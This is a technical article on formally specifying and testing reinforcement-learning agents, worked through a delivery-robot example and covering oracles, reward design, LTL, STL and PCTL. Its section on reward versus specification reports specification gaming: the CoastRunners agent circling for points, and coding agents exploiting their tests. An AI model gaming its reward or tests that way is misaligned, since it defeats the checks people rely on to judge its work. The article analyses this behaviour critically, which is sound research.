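# Formal specification and testing of reinforcement-learning agents

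## Policies, specifications and tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method for game playing, robotics and driving. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Formal specification means stating what the policy has to do, precisely enough to determine whether a recorded run meets the statement. Testing means running the policy in chosen situations and checking the results against that statement. Both practices come from ordinary software engineering and need some adjustment when the behaviour is learned.

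### The Markov decision process

Most of the literature describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and for each s and a these probabilities add up to 1. R assigns a number to each transition. Many definitions add a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step that passes before it arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For example, if a robot's tyres slip when worn, the state has to include how worn they are.

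The agent may see only part of the state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for testing policies, adds an observation function that maps each state to the part the agent receives. A policy, written π, gives each action a probability for each state or observation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for a given state or observation. The policy is usually a neural network, and training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

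An episode is one run of the policy in its environment, and a trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Many papers call this sequence a "trajectory" or "run". *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from formal task descriptions, instead uses "trace" for the sequence obtained by replacing each state with a list of the basic facts true in it.

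### A delivery robot

In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, a robot carries parcels to a dock and can take either of two routes.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | take the edge route | ledge | 1 | −1 |
| start | take the hall route | hall | 1 | −1 |
| ledge | go on | dock | 0.98 | −1 + 10 |
| ledge | go on | fallen | 0.02 | −1 − 5 |
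| hall | go on | dock | 0.5 | −1 + 10 |
| hall | go on | hall | 0.5 | −1 |

Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, docking adds 10 and a fall subtracts 5, with no discounting. The episode ends when the robot docks or falls. The robot has a choice only in the start state, so there are two deterministic policies, the edge policy and the hall policy. A policy can also mix the two, for instance by taking the edge route in 40% of deliveries.

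The 0.02 probability of a fall comes from wet floors, which the five states leave out. The floor is wet in 4% of deliveries. Half of the wet ledge crossings end in a fall and no dry crossing does, so the table's average over wet and dry floors is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. A tester who can pour water on the floor can therefore create at will a situation that occurs in only one in 25 ordinary deliveries.

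The requirement, in words, is that the robot must reach the dock within eight steps, without falling, in at least 99% of deliveries.

### Specifications

Part of that requirement concerns a single delivery, in which the robot must reach the dock within eight steps without falling. One trace is enough to check this part. The trace start, hall, hall, hall, dock takes four steps and passes. The trace start, ledge, fallen fails, and so does any trace in which the robot is still in the hall after its eighth step, even though it has not fallen. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) defines a specification in this way, as a function φ that takes a trajectory and returns true or false. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an equivalent definition using sets, in which a specification is the set of desirable runs among all possible runs. The MDP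 in that paper has no reward function, and the value of a policy is the probability that it produces a run in the set.

The "at least 99%" requirement applies to the policy, so a single delivery cannot satisfy or violate it. Formally, the requirement is P(trace satisfies φ) ≥ 0.99, where the probability is taken over all randomness in the environment and the policy's choices. Much of the research uses no such threshold. *SpecRLBench* and *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* both define the task as finding the policy with the highest probability of satisfying φ. That is a natural goal for a training algorithm, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to release the robot, because even the best possible policy could fall short of 99% in a difficult building, while a mediocre one could exceed it in an easy building.

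A specification is also distinct from the reward, which in the robot's case only penalises falling. Developers can still use the specification in training. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) lists four uses of a specification. Developers can evaluate it only at the end of training and keep it separate from the reward; turn it into a reward that the agent receives when a run ends; turn it into a running signal of progress; or attach it to the learner as a monitor, which extends the policy's state or restricts the actions it may take. Separate evaluation is the most useful to a tester, because training has not already optimised the number being checked.

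All four uses involve checking a formula against a trace as the trace unfolds, which the paper does by a method called progression. After every step, progression rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must still achieve. For example, if the robot has taken one step and stands in the hall, the formula becomes "reach the dock within seven steps without falling". The verdict is true once the robot docks, because nothing remains to be achieved, and false if it falls first, because no continuation can then satisfy the formula.

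### Test cases and oracles

A test case is a starting situation, with any scripted disturbances, in which the tester runs the policy. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is a simulator state and the key fixes every pseudo-random choice the simulator will make. Running policy π from x produces a trajectory, exec(x, π). The oracle is O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), where the testing criterion TC maps a trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. For the robot, s₀ would be the start with a wet floor, and the key would determine whether the robot falls if it crosses the ledge.

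Fixing the key makes a failure repeatable, which makes its cause much easier to find. But each key produces only one random outcome, so a single pass over the wet ledge is almost no evidence of how often the robot falls there. Betten and colleagues also make random policies deterministic by always choosing the most probable action, which can change the behavior being tested. After this conversion, a robot policy that takes the edge route in 40% of deliveries would always take the hall. The tests would never show a fall, even though the robot in the building would still fall sometimes.

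Real test cases have the same form but contain more numbers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that search automatically for failing cases in three simulators. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, each case specifies the car's starting position, and the oracle checks whether the car passes a set point within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, 15 numbers define each case, and a run fails if the robot falls within 300 steps. In CARLA, a driving simulator, 66 numbers define the route, the weather and the other vehicles, and a run fails if the car collides or has not arrived within 200 steps.

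Read literally, the BipedalWalker oracle would pass a robot that stood still for 300 steps. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines terms for this kind of gap. It compares a practical oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that checks only for falls is therefore unsound when the task is to walk forward. The paper's definition also lets an oracle give no verdict on some runs, which is common when the desired behaviour is hard to define.

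### Failures and faults

A failure is a run that violates the specification. A fault is the defect, in the policy or in the code around it, that causes the failure. This distinction is long established in dependable-systems engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. In its terms, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant. If the edge policy is a mistake, for example, it stays hidden in the 96% of deliveries when the floor is dry.

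The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because a failing trace does not show what caused the failure. When the robot falls, the defect may be a policy that tends to choose the ledge, a reward that penalizes falling too little, or a simulator with the wrong friction, in which case the fall might never happen in the real building. Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can also fail because the specification described its function badly. For example, a robot that reaches the dock in two steps after dropping the parcel fully satisfies the requirement above.

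Papers on reinforcement learning use these terms loosely. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) applies "functional fault" to an episode that contains a bad state, such as hitting an obstacle, and "reward fault" to an episode whose total reward falls below a threshold. Both are properties of runs, so in the older vocabulary they are failures at most. Kang and colleagues use "crash" even for a car that climbs its hill too slowly. The difference between failures and faults affects the counts. The most productive tool in their comparison found an average of 11,945 distinct crashes of the BipedalWalker policy in twelve hours, counting crashes as distinct if they had different starting cases or different trajectories. When they grouped the crashes by how the robot moved, they got about 13 clusters. A cluster doesn't identify the underlying defect either,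 but 13 is probably much closer to the number of defects in the policy.

### What learning changes

In a conventional program, a reviewer can find the line that sends the robot over the ledge and ask why it is there, but a learned policy's choices come from all its numerical weights together. The BipedalWalker policy that Kang and colleagues tested has about 690,000 of them. Outcomes are also random. The environment may respond differently to the same action, and training starts from random weights and covers different states each time, so two policies from the same code will usually behave differently, as Betten and colleagues point out. Retraining can also change behaviour anywhere, because all the states of a neural policy share the same weights. An update meant for wet floors may alter what the robot does on dry ones, whereas a programmer who corrects one branch of a program can often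 tell which inputs the correction affects.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often an agent's preferred action changed from one training update to the next in Atari video games. Their agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. A single update, computed from 32 recorded moves in one of the two agents they studied, changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would need, and the median answer was 1,000. Tang and Berseth, in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), examined the same kind of unexpected change in states outside the training batch and proposed a way to reduce it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes policies as becoming more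 stable as training proceeds.

These measurements cover changes in actions, and a changed action is not necessarily worse. Schaul and colleagues found that each update still changed the action in about 5% of states late in training, when the agents' scores had levelled off. Kang and colleagues measured failures instead. They retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes that the tools had found, then ran it on 1,000 fixed test cases. The least successful of six such repairs raised the failure rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. Test results apply only to the policy that was tested, so a retrained policy needs to be tested again.

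### Testing and proof

Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none are left, because a program has far too many possible inputs to test them all. He concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program. That advice is hard to follow for a learned policy. Its weights are a kind of program text, but its behavior also depends on the environment. Whether a robot falls off a ledge, for example, depends partly on the ledge, which the weights do not describe.

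A proof about a policy therefore needs a mathematical model of the environment. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) sets out the standard construction. A deterministic policy picks one action in every state, so fixing the policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by probability alone. We can then compute the probability that a run of the chain has a given property, even if the run never ends. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* likewise computes the exact probability that a policy satisfies its formula, which testing could only estimate. With the hall policy fixed, the delivery robot's model becomes a Markov chain with three states (start, hall and dock). One calculation then covers every delivery the model allows, including very long waits in the hall that a tester is unlikely to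 see.

The calculation applies only to the model, however. If the real floor is wet in 8% of deliveries and the model assumes 4%, the resulting figure does not apply to the real building. The calculation also needs a model that a computer can work through, which is easy with five states but much harder with the 66 numbers of a CARLA test case and all the traffic that follows from them. Tests in the real building use the real floor, but they sample only a few deliveries. Tests in a simulator also cover only a sample, and they depend on a model as much as a proof does, because someone had to program the wet floor.

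## Why the reward is not the specification

The delivery robot's requirement combines four kinds of demand: things that must never happen (a fall), things that must happen (docking), deadlines (eight steps) and tolerated failure rates (1%). These four kinds also cover most requirements for other policies. An engineer who checks each kind in turn is less likely to leave something out. For instance, asking what must never happen brings up the dropped parcel, which the robot's requirement omits.

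*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines safety and reachability requirements for runs that may continue forever. A safety requirement holds if every state in the run is acceptable, and a reachability requirement holds if the run contains at least one target state. A single fall therefore breaks a safety requirement, but no finite recording can show that a robot still waiting in the hall will never reach the dock, because it might arrive later. With the eight-step deadline, a recording of those eight steps is enough to show whether the robot reached the dock in time.

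A tolerated failure rate needs an exact definition of the failure as well as a number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the figures that California collects on self-driving cars. One is miles per disengagement, the average distance driven before the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers this figure, but may also prevent collisions and so raise miles per collision. A limit on disengagements would therefore mean little without a rule for when the driver should take over.

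### What the robot's reward leaves out

The robot's reward includes terms for three of the four demands: −5 for a fall, +10 for docking and −1 for each step, which stands in for the deadline. It has no term for the 99% requirement. Training also adds the three terms together, so saving enough time can offset the penalty for a fall. The ninth step makes the delivery late, but it carries the same −1 penalty as the third. Dropping the parcel carries no penalty, so a policy that drops every parcel can score as well as one that drops none.

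The average total for each route follows from the table of transitions. The edge route always takes two steps and ends at the dock 98% of the time. The hall route takes one step to reach the hall and an average of two more to leave it, because each attempt succeeds half the time. It always ends at the dock eventually.

- Edge policy: −2 + 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 5 = 7.7
- Hall policy: −3 + 10 = 7.0

The edge policy is therefore the best by reward, but it breaks the 99% requirement, so a training algorithm that works perfectly produces the wrong policy. The hall policy meets the requirement. It misses the deadline only if seven attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of 1 in 128, so about 99.2% of its deliveries succeed.

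Training would favour the hall policy only if the fall penalty exceeded 40, eight times the value in the table. With a penalty of F, the edge policy earns 7.8 − 0.02F on average, which equals the hall policy's 7.0 when F is 40. During training, the average total climbs and levels off near 7.7, which gives the designer no reason to suspect a problem.

The threshold of 40 also depends on how often the floor is wet, so a designer couldn't look it up once and reuse it on every floor. If the floor were wet in 3% of deliveries instead of 4%, the edge policy would fall in 1.5% of deliveries and the threshold would rise to about 57. A penalty of 50, which produces the hall policy on the wetter floor, would then produce the edge policy, even though the requirement is the same and the edge policy still succeeds in only 98.5% of deliveries.

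### The specification wanted, written and revealed

In 2018 Ortega and Maini, then at DeepMind, distinguished three kinds of specification, and much of the later literature has adopted their distinction. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain it with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes down to train the robot, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

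*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the two gaps. A difference between the ideal and the design leads to specification gaming, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. A difference between the design and the behaviour leads to goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers wrote down. The delivery robot shows only the first gap. Its edge policy maximises the written reward exactly, so longer training would not help. If training had missed a safer policy that earned more than 7.7, it would make sense to examine the training instead.

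"Design specification" usually refers to the reward, but *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "specification" more broadly, to include the training environment and the learning algorithm. A formal requirement that a tester checks is a second written version of what the designer wants. It can be wrong too, as the dropped parcel shows, but when the reward and the requirement rank policies differently, the designer learns that at least one needs correcting.

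OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

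DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. The points for targets changed which policy was best. One kind of shaping avoids this by rewarding the agent for changes in a value assigned to each state. Without discounting, an agent that returns to its starting state then gains no net reward from shaping, because the gains and losses in value cancel. The general problem is still open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, and scalable methods for finding loopholes in specifications among its research topics. Coding agents that exploit their tests are a current example of reward hacking.

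### Crash rates in published driving rewards

CoastRunners is a single game, and its designers noticed the problem as soon as they watched the boat. Knox and colleagues looked for less visible problems in published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of an imagined trip without a trained policy.

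In one imagined trip, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In a third, it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank success first, staying parked second and crashing last, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crashed trip a higher total than the parked one.

A second comparison exposed the other two. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest crash, driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

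p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

where G is a trip's total reward. Solving for p gives the crash rate at which the reward makes driving no better than staying at home. Knox and colleagues converted this rate into kilometres per collision. For each crashed trip there are p/(1 − p) successful ones, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route, so the distance is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

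American drivers aged 16 and 17 have the most collisions per kilometre of any age group, and multiplying their risk by 37 gives an estimated rate for drunk drivers of that age. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers would still score as well as one that stayed parked.

The delivery robot's reward does no better. Suppose the robot could stay parked for a total of 0. A successful trip along the edge earns 8 and a fall earns −7, so a robot that fell on 53% of its trips would score as well on average as one that never left. Raising the fall penalty to 40 only lowers this break-even rate to 16%, and lowering it to 1% would take a penalty of 790. The threshold of 40 is much lower than 790 because it comes from comparing the edge with the hall, which is a good alternative, rather than with staying parked.

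The driving result has some limits. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, although a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The calculation also ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Finally, the calculation measures what the rewards rank highly, so the trained cars may have crashed much less often than the rewards would allow.

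Designers also have a practical reason to choose a lenient penalty. A policy crashes constantly early in training, and under a harsh penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest setting the true penalty at the level people would accept, then starting training with a lower one and raising it as the policy improves. They did not test the idea.

All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had written a first version and then adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably. The researchers often relied on their own judgement to decide what was acceptable, and a tester cannot recover that standard from the weights in the final reward.

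### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Better numbers would fix the robot's choice of route and probably many of the driving rewards, but for some tasks no numbers work. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition, as the robot's reward does. They considered three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward gives the right result.

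Their main counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. A policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. For simplicity, suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, so its total reward is the sum of its rewards in the two states.

A policy is acceptable here if it takes different actions on the left and right. Of the two policies that take action 1 on the left, the acceptable one takes action 2 on the right, so for it to rank higher, action 2 must earn more than action 1 on the right. Of the two that take action 2 on the left, the acceptable one takes action 1 on the right, so action 1 must earn more there. These requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward ranks the acceptable policies above the others.

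A Markov reward scores each action separately, so it can fail to capture a task in which the right action in one state depends on what the policy does in another. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks, when the state records only its position. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every case some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters when an agent is trained in one building and deployed in another.

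More memory often solves the problem. If the state also records the previous action, the reward function can simply reward the agent for switching. Methods that translate formulas into rewards often add memory similarly. However, Alur and colleagues proved that some formulas have no such translation into discounted rewards if the environment's own states stay the same.

### The reward hypothesis

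Many researchers nevertheless hold that a suitable reward always exists. This is the reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and require that policies producing the same histories rank equally. A Markov reward that matches the goal, with a discount that may vary from one transition to the next, then exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

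- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
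- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility and guarantee that every whole history has a numerical value u. The fifth lets us split that value into rewards for single steps, so that a history beginning with step t and continuing as h has the value u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom because the better action on the right depends on the action already taken on the left, and γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1, can shrink a preference but cannot reverse it.

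The robot's 99% requirement breaks independence. If the goal is to earn as much as possible while meeting the requirement, the hall policy is better than the edge policy, which doesn't meet it. This ranking reverses when each policy is used for 10% of deliveries and the hall policy for the other 90%. The first mixture is still the hall policy and earns 7.0. The second succeeds in 99.1% of all deliveries and earns 7.07, so it meets the requirement and earns more. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such constraints can also break continuity.

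The best policy for this goal takes the edge in about 18% of deliveries, which lowers the success rate to exactly 99%. No reward makes that policy the only optimal one, because the average total reward changes linearly with the share of edge deliveries. Either one of the two pure policies is best or all the mixtures tie.

An engineer may have to meet a sharp threshold that a customer or regulator has set, and testing has to cover that requirement as it stands. This holds even if, as a defender of the hypothesis can reasonably argue, people should not want a sharp threshold, since 98.9% is hardly worse than 99%. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when a Markov reward can express three further groups of goals: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

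Even when all five axioms hold, the theorem is of little use to a tester. Constructing the reward requires the complete preference, so somebody must already know which outcomes are better than others. The tester usually has only the reward that a designer wrote, which may be nothing like the theorem's. A reward also does not define a passing score. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every total by ten but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a total means nothing on its own. In CoastRunners, no minimum score could have separated the boats that finished from the boat that circled, because the circling boat scored higher.

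For single deliveries, a pass mark of 2 on the robot's reward happens to separate successes from failures. A delivery that reaches the dock in n steps earns 10 − n, so on-time deliveries earn at least 2, late ones earn at most 1, and falls earn −7. But setting the pass mark at 2 requires knowing the eight-step deadline. A tester who had only the reward would see that a delivery earned 1 but could not tell whether it missed the deadline or was just slow.

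## Writing a requirement as a formula

With a formula, an engineer can check whether each delivery met the requirement, including its deadline, which the robot's reward could not show. The engineer chooses the basic facts the formula can use, chooses a logic, writes the formula and sets its time bounds.

The basic facts are atomic propositions, each of which is true or false in every state. The delivery robot needs two, *dock* and *fallen*. A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state, so the list for the hall is empty. On a real robot, someone has to decide what tilt angle counts as a fall and how close to the dock counts as docked. A formula cannot cover a fact that has no proposition. To forbid dropped parcels, the engineer has to add a third proposition, *carrying*, and make sure the state records whether the robot still holds the parcel. *Reinforcement Learning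 with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) attaches the labels to transitions instead of states, which lets a formula forbid an action as well as a situation.

The choice of logic depends on the kind of requirement. Linear temporal logic (LTL) covers the order of events in a run, signal temporal logic (STL) covers measured quantities and real time, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) covers the probability that a run has some property.

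### Linear temporal logic

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) builds LTL formulas from atomic propositions, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and four temporal operators.

| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| G p | always | p is true at this step and all later ones |
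| F p | eventually | p is true at this step or some later one |
| p U q | until | q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step. Many standard exercises in reinforcement learning have short formulas. The formula is G up for balancing a pole on a cart, F goal for driving a weak car out of a valley, and F G up for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there.

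Without the deadline and the 99%, the robot's requirement is ¬fallen U dock. The trace start, hall, hall, dock satisfies it, because *dock* is true in the fourth state and *fallen* is false in the three before it. The similar formula G ¬fallen ∧ F dock also forbids a fall after docking. The two are equivalent for this robot only because its episodes end at the dock. Even short formulas are easy to misread, as the next section discusses.

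Operators can also be nested. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written as ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p). The car must eventually visit a station, having visited none before, and from the next step on it must never visit one again.

Plain LTL has no operator for time limits, so a deadline takes one "next" operator (X) per step. "Dock within two steps" is dock ∨ X (dock ∨ X dock), and the robot's eight-step deadline needs eight Xs. Most people use a shorthand such as F≤8 dock or ¬fallen U≤8 dock.

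LTL applies to infinite runs, whereas a tester has recordings that end. Finite-trace LTL, often written LTLf, keeps the same operators but applies them only up to the last recorded state. G p means that p is true until the recording ends. X p is false in the last state because there is no next one, and a second, weaker "next" operator is true there. Some formulas change meaning on a finite trace, such as F G up, which is true whenever the pendulum is upright in the last state, even if it was only swinging past.

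Finite-trace LTL suits episodes with a natural end, such as docking, better than recordings cut short by a time limit. If the recording stops after three steps with the robot still in the hall, F dock is false, even though the robot might have docked on the fourth step.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

STL replaces yes-or-no propositions with inequalities over measured quantities and gives each temporal operator a time interval. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses inequalities of the form μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ computes a number from the state. STL suits requirements about distances, speeds and temperatures, where a near miss matters.

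A trace that satisfies an STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures the margin. We compute it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For an inequality μ(s) ≥ 0, the value is μ(s).
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller value, and for "or", the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value in the interval, and for "eventually", the largest.
- For "φ until ψ", take each moment in the interval, find the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it, and keep the largest result.

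A positive value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the trace violates it. Zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes.

Suppose the delivery robot has to stay more than 0.2 m from the ledge at all times and come within 0.5 m of the dock at some time. A recording with one reading per second gives these margins:

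| Time (s) | Distance to ledge (m) | Ledge margin (distance − 0.2) | Distance to dock (m) | Dock margin (0.5 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The ledge requirement is an "always", so its value is the smallest ledge margin, 0.1. The dock requirement is an "eventually", so its value is the largest dock margin, 0.3. The robot has to meet both, so the whole formula's value is the smaller of the two, 0.1. The robot passed, but with only 10 cm to spare at the ledge.

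If every distance reading were wrong by slightly less than 0.1 m, the robot would still have passed. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) gives a general theorem that the computed value is never larger than the shift in the signal needed to change the verdict. The value can be smaller than that shift. For example, every distance satisfies "below 0.5 m or above 0.4 m", so no shift can change the verdict, but a distance of 0.45 m has a value of only 0.05.

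The value measures distance, not lateness. With a deadline of two seconds instead of three, the dock requirement's value drops to −0.5, because the robot was half a metre outside the docking zone when time ran out. The value does not show that the robot arrived one second later. Formulas that combine units have a similar problem, since "and" would compare a margin of 0.1 m directly with one of 0.3 m/s. An engineer usually has to rescale the quantities first.

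Recordings also have to be long enough and have frequent enough readings. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) computes the necessary length by adding up the upper time limits of nested operators and taking the largest sum. Suppose one event must occur between 1 and 6 seconds after every moment of the first 20 seconds, and another must occur between 2 and 25 seconds from the start. The recording must then last 26 seconds, the larger of 20 + 6 and 25. With one reading per second, the robot could come within 0.2 m of the ledge between readings without affecting the robustness value. *RTAMT* (2020), which describes a tool for computing robustness values, assumes that a signal keeps its last value until the next reading.

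Averaging robustness over many runs can hide failures. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 1 in 60% of runs and −0.1 in the rest, while another has a robustness of 0.1 in every run. The first policy has the higher average, 0.56, even though it violates the formula in 40% of runs and the second never does. For this reason Bozkurt and colleagues train for the probability of satisfying the formula and report average robustness only as an extra measure.

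### Probabilistic computation tree logic

LTL and STL formulas apply to single runs, so neither can express the 99% in the robot's requirement. PCTL adds an operator P, with a threshold, around a formula about runs. The full requirement is

P≥0.99 (¬fallen U≤8 dock).

In words, with probability at least 0.99, the robot does not fall before it docks, and it docks within eight steps.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, evaluate such formulas on the Markov chain that results from fixing a trained policy. A PCTL formula is either true or false at each state of that chain. At the start state, the robot's formula is true for the hall policy, which succeeds in 99.2% of deliveries, and false for the edge policy, which succeeds in 98%. Engineers can also leave out the threshold and ask for the probability itself. A program called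 a model checker computes it, using methods described in a later section.

PCTL suits requirements with a tolerated failure rate, but it allows only one temporal operator directly inside each probability operator P. It therefore can't directly express "visit the depot and later the dock" with a single probability for the whole sequence. An engineer can instead write the requirement in LTL and set a threshold on the probability of satisfying it, which several model checkers support.

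The time bound U≤8 counts steps, and a trace with eight steps contains nine states. If the engineer counted eight states instead, the robot would have only seven steps. The hall policy would then fail whenever six attempts in a row failed, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Only 98.4% of its deliveries would succeed, and neither policy would meet the requirement.

### What a finite trace can settle

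A safety property is one that a finite trace can refute, such as never falling. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, such as eventually docking. Yang and colleagues also use a class called guarantee, for formulas that a finite trace can confirm. Formulas in both safety and guarantee are finitary, which means that a fixed number of steps, H, is always enough to decide whether they hold.

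| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall | G ¬fallen | no | yes |
| Eventually dock | F dock | yes | no |
| Keep returning to the charger | G F charger | no | no |
| Dock within eight steps without falling | ¬fallen U≤8 dock | yes | yes |

This determines which results a test can give. A test of "never fall" can find a failure, but passing it only means that the robot did not fall during the recording. A test of "eventually dock" can only pass or stay undecided. A test of "keep returning to the charger" always stays undecided, whether the recorded robot visits the charger every minute or never visits it.

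Simulators often hide this problem by ending every run after a fixed number of steps. For example, the 200-step limit in the MountainCar tests of Kang and colleagues replaces F goal with F≤200 goal. A car that needs 210 steps then fails, so the limit becomes part of the requirement. It is better to choose the deadline deliberately and write it into the formula. If a recording ends before the deadline for some other reason, such as a simulator crash, the tester should mark the run as undecided.

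### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

The same distinction determines which guarantees a learning algorithm can have. Suppose an agent has to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula in an environment with unknown transition probabilities. The usual guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. After N observed transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because they are unknown.

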